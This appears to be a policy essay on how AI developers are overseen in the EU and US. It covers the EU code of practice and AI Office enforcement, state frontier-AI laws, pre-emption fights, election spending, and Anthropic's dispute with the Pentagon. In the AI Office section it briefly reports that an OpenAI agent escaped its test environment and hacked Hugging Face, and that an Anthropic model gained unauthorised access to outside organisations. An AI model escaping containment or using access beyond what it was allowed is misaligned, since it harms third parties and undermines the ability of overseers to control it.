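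The first list, on 1 August 2025, had 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21, plus xAI, but all the large firms remained. Of the nine American companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, six signed the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only part of it, and Meta and Inflection stayed out. None of the Seoul signatories from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates or China is on the list.

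OpenAI called the code a workable way to meet European rules and expand in the region, The Decoder reported. Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Before Microsoft signed, the company's Brad Smith told Reuters that he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

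xAI said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore signed only the safety chapter, and must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The chapter it chose gives officials the most insight into a dangerous model, so its partial signature is worth more for oversight than the full signature of a small firm to which that chapter doesn't apply.

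Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Meta also said it shared other businesses' concerns about overreach. The EU's courts would have to decide whether the code goes beyond the Act, and no firm has yet asked them to. The Act's duty to assess and reduce risks is worded generally, so a detailed list of measures could be read as either a fair interpretation of that duty or an addition to it.

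### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that the office now expects firms to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

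Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests to developers of the most advanced models covered how the firms prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model. They also covered the access firms gave to outside evaluators, their response to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of models after release. Questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A firm that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

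The hardest case so far involves two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the firms had changed.

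Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both firms, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Any case would test the limits of the Act, which exempts research. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, but people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. If the experts are right, the law has a gap at the stage when American and British testers often see a model by agreement.

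The office is also small for its task. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. The campaign group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain and other groups also warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what firms declare about themselves, and asked for staff who could verify those claims.

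### What the digital omnibus changed

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025 as part of a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

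| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for older general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
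| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

In other respects the omnibus made the law stricter. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. ChatGPT is one such system, so the AI Office alone now supervises both the chatbot and the OpenAI model it runs on.

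### American pressure through trade

In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission to object to the draft code, Bloomberg reported. In a statement setting out a trade deal that August, the US and the EU agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Their specific promises concerned fees for using telecoms networks and customs duties on electronic transmissions, and the statement did not mention the AI Act. In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick used issue linkage to seek less regulation, tying lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

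The threats continued in 2026. Soares reports that after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay a very big price.

There is little sign that this pressure changed the law for general-purpose models. Providers' duties and the Commission's powers both began on schedule, and the omnibus gave the AI Office a larger role. Six large American firms signed the entire code despite American opposition to it. They had customers in Europe and had to comply with the law there regardless of the US government's view of it.

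The delay to the high-risk rules looks more like a concession, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that American pressure was among the reasons for it. But Lutnick made his offer on steel five days after the Commission had published its proposal. The Commission also had domestic reasons for the delay, since the technical standards that companies needed were not ready and European firms had been asking for more time. American pressure may have strengthened the case for a delay that many Europeans already wanted.

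Any effect of the threat of retaliation would be hardest to detect in enforcement, because a regulator can simply open fewer cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the Commission's leaders were undecided about stronger regulation, partly because of the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement of the Act was not at the level he would like. However, the Commission fined Google despite the risk of retaliation, and the two firms it is questioning most closely about AI are both American. Four months without a fine is not unusual for a new regulator, so it is weak evidence of fear. Dropping the OpenAI and Anthropic cases during a trade dispute would be stronger evidence, unless the research exemption explained the decision.

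### Meta outside the code

Meta still has to meet every duty in the Act after refusing the code, but it has to show its compliance in another way. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that a firm outside the code compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the differences. The Commission also warns that such a firm may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the firm works.

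Meta therefore keeps some freedom to choose its methods, but the code remains the obvious standard for judging them. Meta's refusal is also narrower than Kaplan's language suggested. De Biase (2026) reports in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that Meta had accepted a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content by August 2026. Meta seems to object more to the terms of the general-purpose AI code than to codes of practice in general.

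Meta's refusal has had no visible consequences so far. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not fined Meta under the Act or announced an investigation of its models. Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it had received one of the August requests, so it may be facing extra questions in private. Meta also has more time to bring some of its models into line with the Act. The deadline for Llama 4, for example, is August 2027 because the model came out in April 2025.

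Signatories have not gained much visible protection. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, but they are closer to a formal investigation than Meta, which did not sign, because their models broke into other organisations' systems. Signing may save a firm paperwork in ordinary times, but it does not protect the firm after a serious incident. It could matter more once the Commission starts to impose fines, since Meta would have no commitments under the code that could reduce a fine.

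## American state laws and the federal attempt to override them

Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so the binding duties on American firms that build frontier models come mainly from California, New York and Illinois. Their laws are mild compared with the EU's AI Act, but they maintained a threat of regulation while the White House promised not to limit AI. AI firms and investors have since spent tens of millions of dollars on opposing sides of whether Congress should override the state laws.

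### California's veto and second attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and the attorney general could have sued to enforce this. That would have come close to step 4 on the scale of depth.

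OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California and that the federal government should set such rules. Meta said it would endanger open-source models and fragment regulation. Anthropic asked for changes, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred, and Wiener accepted several of them. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's subsequent letter to Governor Gavin Newsom as tentative support for the amended bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

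Newsom then asked a group of experts for a better approach, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". The bill requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but gives nobody the power to block a release. An earlier draft required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

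Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, though the company would have preferred a consistent federal approach, according to Shen and Lim in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Meta called the law a positive step. The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose corporate partners include Google, lobbied against the bill.

In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a firm as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement with CAISI, the federal testing centre, so its voluntary cooperation with the federal government would have counted as compliance with state law.

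### How New York's bill shrank

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original text required yearly safety reviews and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta and IBM founded, called the bill unworkable.

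After lobbying by the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling the bill back (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). Her stated reason, given in a memorandum, was that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*). City & State New York (2025) describes her proposal as a complete rewrite, which legislators at first could not accept. They won some concessions, and in December 2025 Hochul signed the original bill on the understanding that they would amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

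The maximum fines in New York's RAISE Act fell to a tenth of the original amounts. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the legislature replaced much of the text with California's. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that an audit requirement was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The 72-hour deadline stayed in the law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. That power may matter more than the smaller fines, because the office can add detail to the duties without another vote in the legislature.

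OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when Hochul signed New York's bill in December, while calling for federal legislation. By then she had the milder text of California's SB 53 available. Firms that had backed SB 53 had therefore helped to supply the replacement for New York's stricter text, whether or not they intended to.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois went further than California and New York. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the House unanimously and the Senate with only five votes against, according to the Daily Herald. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Latham & Watkins says neither of the other two states has such a requirement. This puts Illinois at step 3 on the scale, access for outside testers, although the auditor will mainly examine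 the firm's procedures.

TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The objection has some merit, since there is no settled method for auditing the safety of a frontier model. Illinois partly avoids the problem by having auditors check whether a firm follows its own published framework, but this means a firm with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

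OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that the audits would affect most, supported the bill, although a trade group for their industry resisted it. An OpenAI spokesperson called it a "thoughtful framework for frontier AI safety", according to the blog anintent.

The table compares the three laws with the bill that Newsom vetoed. It shows the duties of the largest developers, since smaller ones have fewer.

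| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training cost | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| What they must publish | Safety protocol | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Safety framework and other risk documents | Safety framework |
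| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 |

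A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $500 million a year, far less than the EU's AI Act allows. The state laws probably influence firms more through publicity, and through the risk that a prosecutor could use a broken promise against them, than through fines.

### The attempts in Congress

A federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter (pre-emption) could remove this pressure in every state at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing for the ban. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill, and an attempt that autumn to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill also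 failed.

A more balanced proposal, the Great American AI Act, followed in June 2026. The draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

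This draft's audit rules were stricter than those in any state law, so pre-emption need not mean weaker oversight. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A separate AI bill stalled in the Senate on 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord.

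As of early December 2026, Congress had neither pre-empted state AI laws nor passed a general AI safety law. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to remain after the election, but think that a federal standard and tougher oversight have become possible. A federal standard would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

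### The executive order against state laws

With Congress unwilling to act, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. IAPP describes the order's two main tools as lawsuits by the Justice Department and cuts in federal broadband funding. In the order, Trump also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws.

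The order had little immediate effect on New York. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later and wrote on X, "The federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI." The order may even have made signing more attractive to a Democratic governor, though her agreement with the legislature had already weakened the bill.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) makes this argument against the administration and has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States can still lose money, and a long lawsuit could discourage others from legislating. The main test in court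 concerns Colorado's AI law, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* traces to worries about discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The three frontier laws have survived so far. California's remains in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

### A patchwork, a race with China, or a gap to fill

Firms that want pre-emption argue that they cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, agree that Illinois has added to a patchwork. A developer that has a serious incident will soon have to report it to different officials in three states, under different deadlines. If each state also defines an incident slightly differently, the developer's lawyers will have to classify the same event three times during an emergency.

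State laws on frontier safety, however, are fairly uniform. New York copied much of California's text, and Illinois drew on both. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework". A firm can comply with all three laws by preparing one framework, reporting within the shortest deadline and hiring an auditor. The complaint about a patchwork is stronger for AI law in general, where state legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills in 2025 on subjects from chatbots to hiring. It would also become stronger for frontier models if a fourth state passed an incompatible law.

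The second argument is about China. Leading the Future, a political network that wants lighter regulation, opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). A ban on releasing a model could plausibly make an American firm lose its lead over a Chinese rival. Publishing a safety framework seems much less likely to do so, especially as the largest firms had already promised to publish one at the Seoul summit. Anthropic also cites competition with China, but to argue for tighter export controls on chips. The rivalry alone therefore doesn't determine how much oversight a firm will accept, because firms use it to support opposite policies.

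Supporters of state laws reply that the states are filling a gap. Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for others "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. This is a good argument against removing state laws before Congress has replaced them. It is a weaker one against a strong federal law, because a model's dangers cross state borders and a small state office will struggle to employ specialists like CAISI's.

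### The money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favour light AI regulation and one national set of rules. It works through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network said it had raised more than $140 million by April 2026.

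A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and again in July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first gift as money to back candidates, but Anthropic (2026) says that neither donation may be used to influence an election. Even with that restriction, the gifts can free other donors' money for campaigns by covering the nonprofit's other costs. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

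Meta set up at least four super PACs of its own, with more than $65 million between them, according to The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*. One focuses on California, where Meta has faced the most legislation.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and ran in June for the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th congressional district. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had shown that sponsoring an AI law could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising, but the nomination still went to a supporter of regulation.

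The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races, and Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate election. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans that either network supported in close races also lost.

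AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. That figure excludes Meta's state-level campaigns and candidates' spending on advertisements made with AI. The $250 million total in White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, includes this $79 million and a much larger sum from the cryptocurrency industry.

The election results don't fully support Public First's claim that they were a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Democrats did well across the country, voters were angry about data centres, and Public First lost races too. It spent $960,000 in a primary to support Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who then lost. Its clearest success was in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent Gabe Evans, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. The elections did show that money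 could not reliably protect opponents of regulation. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Do firms back weak rules to avoid strong ones?

A firm might support a mild law because it believes in the law or because the law replaces a harsher one. The bargaining model predicts the second motive, but a public endorsement doesn't show which motive a firm has. Better evidence comes from what the firm asks for when no harsher law is likely, which clauses it tries to remove, and whether it would accept an override of state laws with no federal law to replace them.

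Anthropic does fairly well on these tests. In February 2026, it opposed pre-emption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. By July, it was saying that transparency rules were insufficient and that governments should ultimately be able to block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. None of the three state laws contains such a power, so the request is hard to explain as an attempt to head off stronger rules. Self-interest could explain it, because Anthropic markets itself as the careful firm and would benefit from a law that made rivals spend as much on safety. Its record in 2024 also counts against it, because Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement when a bill that could have stopped releases was close to passing.

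OpenAI's record fits the strategic explanation better. It opposed SB 1047, asked California to accept federal or European arrangements in place of its own, and then supported audits in Illinois. According to anintent, it had earlier backed another Illinois bill that would have protected AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm. An audit costs a large firm relatively little, but a lawsuit after a catastrophe could ruin it, so a firm that wanted to avoid the most expensive rules would accept audits and resist liability. But OpenAI might have changed its mind between 2024 and 2026, as models became more dangerous. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future were his own, so they are poor evidence of what the company wants.

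Trade groups make it harder to tell whether a company sincerely supports oversight, because a company can praise a bill in public while an association it pays dues to works against it. Drafts and correspondence, especially from the negotiations that removed audits from New York's law, would help show which firm asked for which change. The new Congress may provide a clearer test if it proposes a federal law that is as strict as Illinois's and leaves states free to go further. A firm that sincerely supports oversight would have little reason to oppose such a law, while a firm that mainly wants to be rid of state laws would gain almost nothing from it.

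## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, and the government tried to shut the company out of federal work. The department was already buying Claude and wanted fewer limits on its use, rather than an inspection of the models. The dispute still matters for oversight because it shows what a government can do to a firm that refuses a request, and whether a bitter quarrel in one area ends cooperation in others. It also tests GO-Science's claim about conflict, since American forces used Claude in military operations that year.

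### The contracts and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

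Anthropic gave the department more freedom than it gave its commercial customers. Its policy allowed offensive hacking and analyzing foreign intelligence, for example, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means to block those requests.

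In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

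Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply-chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

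The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

### What rival firms and their staff did

The department had other suppliers. GenAI.mil started in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department also brought in OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. Under his January order, these firms' new contracts should contain the clause on lawful use, though the order does not prove what each firm signed.

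OpenAI announced a new deal with the department within hours of the break, as JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* also describes. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. Whether or not he was right, OpenAI's willingness to sign weakened Anthropic's position, because the department could now replace Claude with another leading model.

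The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, who filed in a personal capacity. Other supporting briefs came from 149 former judges, former service secretaries, Catholic theologians and civil liberties groups. TechNet, the trade group that opposed Illinois's audits, and three other industry associations jointly filed another. The only brief supporting the department came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. People who file court briefs are not a representative sample of the public, but the range of Anthropic's supporters suggests that many were more concerned about the precedent than about Claude.

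### The government's tools

The department could simply have ended its contract with Anthropic, which would have cost the company at most the remainder of the $200 million. No one disputed the department's right to change suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move.

A supply-chain designation also stops other contractors from using the supplier's products in their work for the department. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws that define the risk differently, and challenges under each law go to a different court.

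| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may, among other things, "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
| Effect | Excludes the supplier from work on national security systems | Excludes the supplier's products from the department's supply chain |
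| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Neither law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, as the government's lawyers later conceded. Read literally, the ban would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the military, to stop selling it to Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

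In the bargaining model, a threat of that size should make a firm willing to accept more, but Anthropic refused. It may have valued the two limits very highly, which also supported its reputation as the careful firm, or it may have doubted that the threat was legal.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Act's information-gathering powers to require firms to report test results. Hegseth threatened to use the Act to change the terms on which Anthropic supplied its product, and it is unclear whether the Act allows this. The rules for such orders let a company reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and the department could have replied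 that Anthropic had already relaxed the policy for military customers. No court has had to decide, because Hegseth didn't carry out the threat.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. The threats are partly compatible, because a military that depends on a product has more reason to worry about whether its supplier is reliable. But a government that feared sabotage would be unlikely to want to force a company it suspected to keep supplying it.

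### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

The department had justified its designation with a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was also its negotiator. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before using it. The government then relied on the concern that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same.

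She concluded that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, though the law requires it, and that the government had not given Anthropic a proper chance to respond. She ruled that the government had punished the company for its speech. Michael's memorandum complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after writing it, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

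The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this law requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and that the department can't use old versions forever. He found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

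Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, since it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that, on the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and it reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain. Only Lin reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which look most like punishment. The courts mainly disagree about motive. Katsas's explanation is plausible for the narrower exclusion, because Hegseth had said on 24 February that he would designate Anthropic if it refused the clause. However, Lin found no discussion of a supply-chain risk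 in the record until the negotiations had become public, so if Anthropic had refused privately, the department might only have cancelled the contract.

Neither case is over. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

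Winning the case would not restore Anthropic's contract with the department. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported that a government lawyer had said the department would finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September. The department had stopped using them by early October. Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose other suppliers.

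### Did military operations harden the department's position?

According to TechSpot, the US military used Claude in the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the war with Iran. The department made its original demand in autumn 2025, before both operations, so neither can explain it.

The Venezuelan raid made the quarrel worse. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad, and press reports identified the contractor as the software company Palantir and the operation as the raid. Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Michael still gave the episode as the last of his reasons why the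 risk had grown, and stressed that it came "during a time of active military operations". Hegseth issued his order on contract language six days after the raid, but the order was part of a general AI strategy, so the timing may be a coincidence.

The Iran war began within a day of the February deadline, too late to have caused the ultimatum, although officials preparing for war may have wanted certainty about their software. The war's influence on the litigation is much clearer. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the supply of vital AI "during an active military conflict".

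GO-Science expects conflict to make cooperation harder in general. In this dispute, it made the department less tolerant of a supplier's limits and an appeals court less willing to intervene, which strengthened the government's position against Anthropic. It did not drive AI firms as a group away from the military, since OpenAI moved closer to it just as Anthropic was leaving. A war may therefore make refusing a government more damaging for a firm without making every firm more willing to accept the drawbacks of agreeing.

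### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

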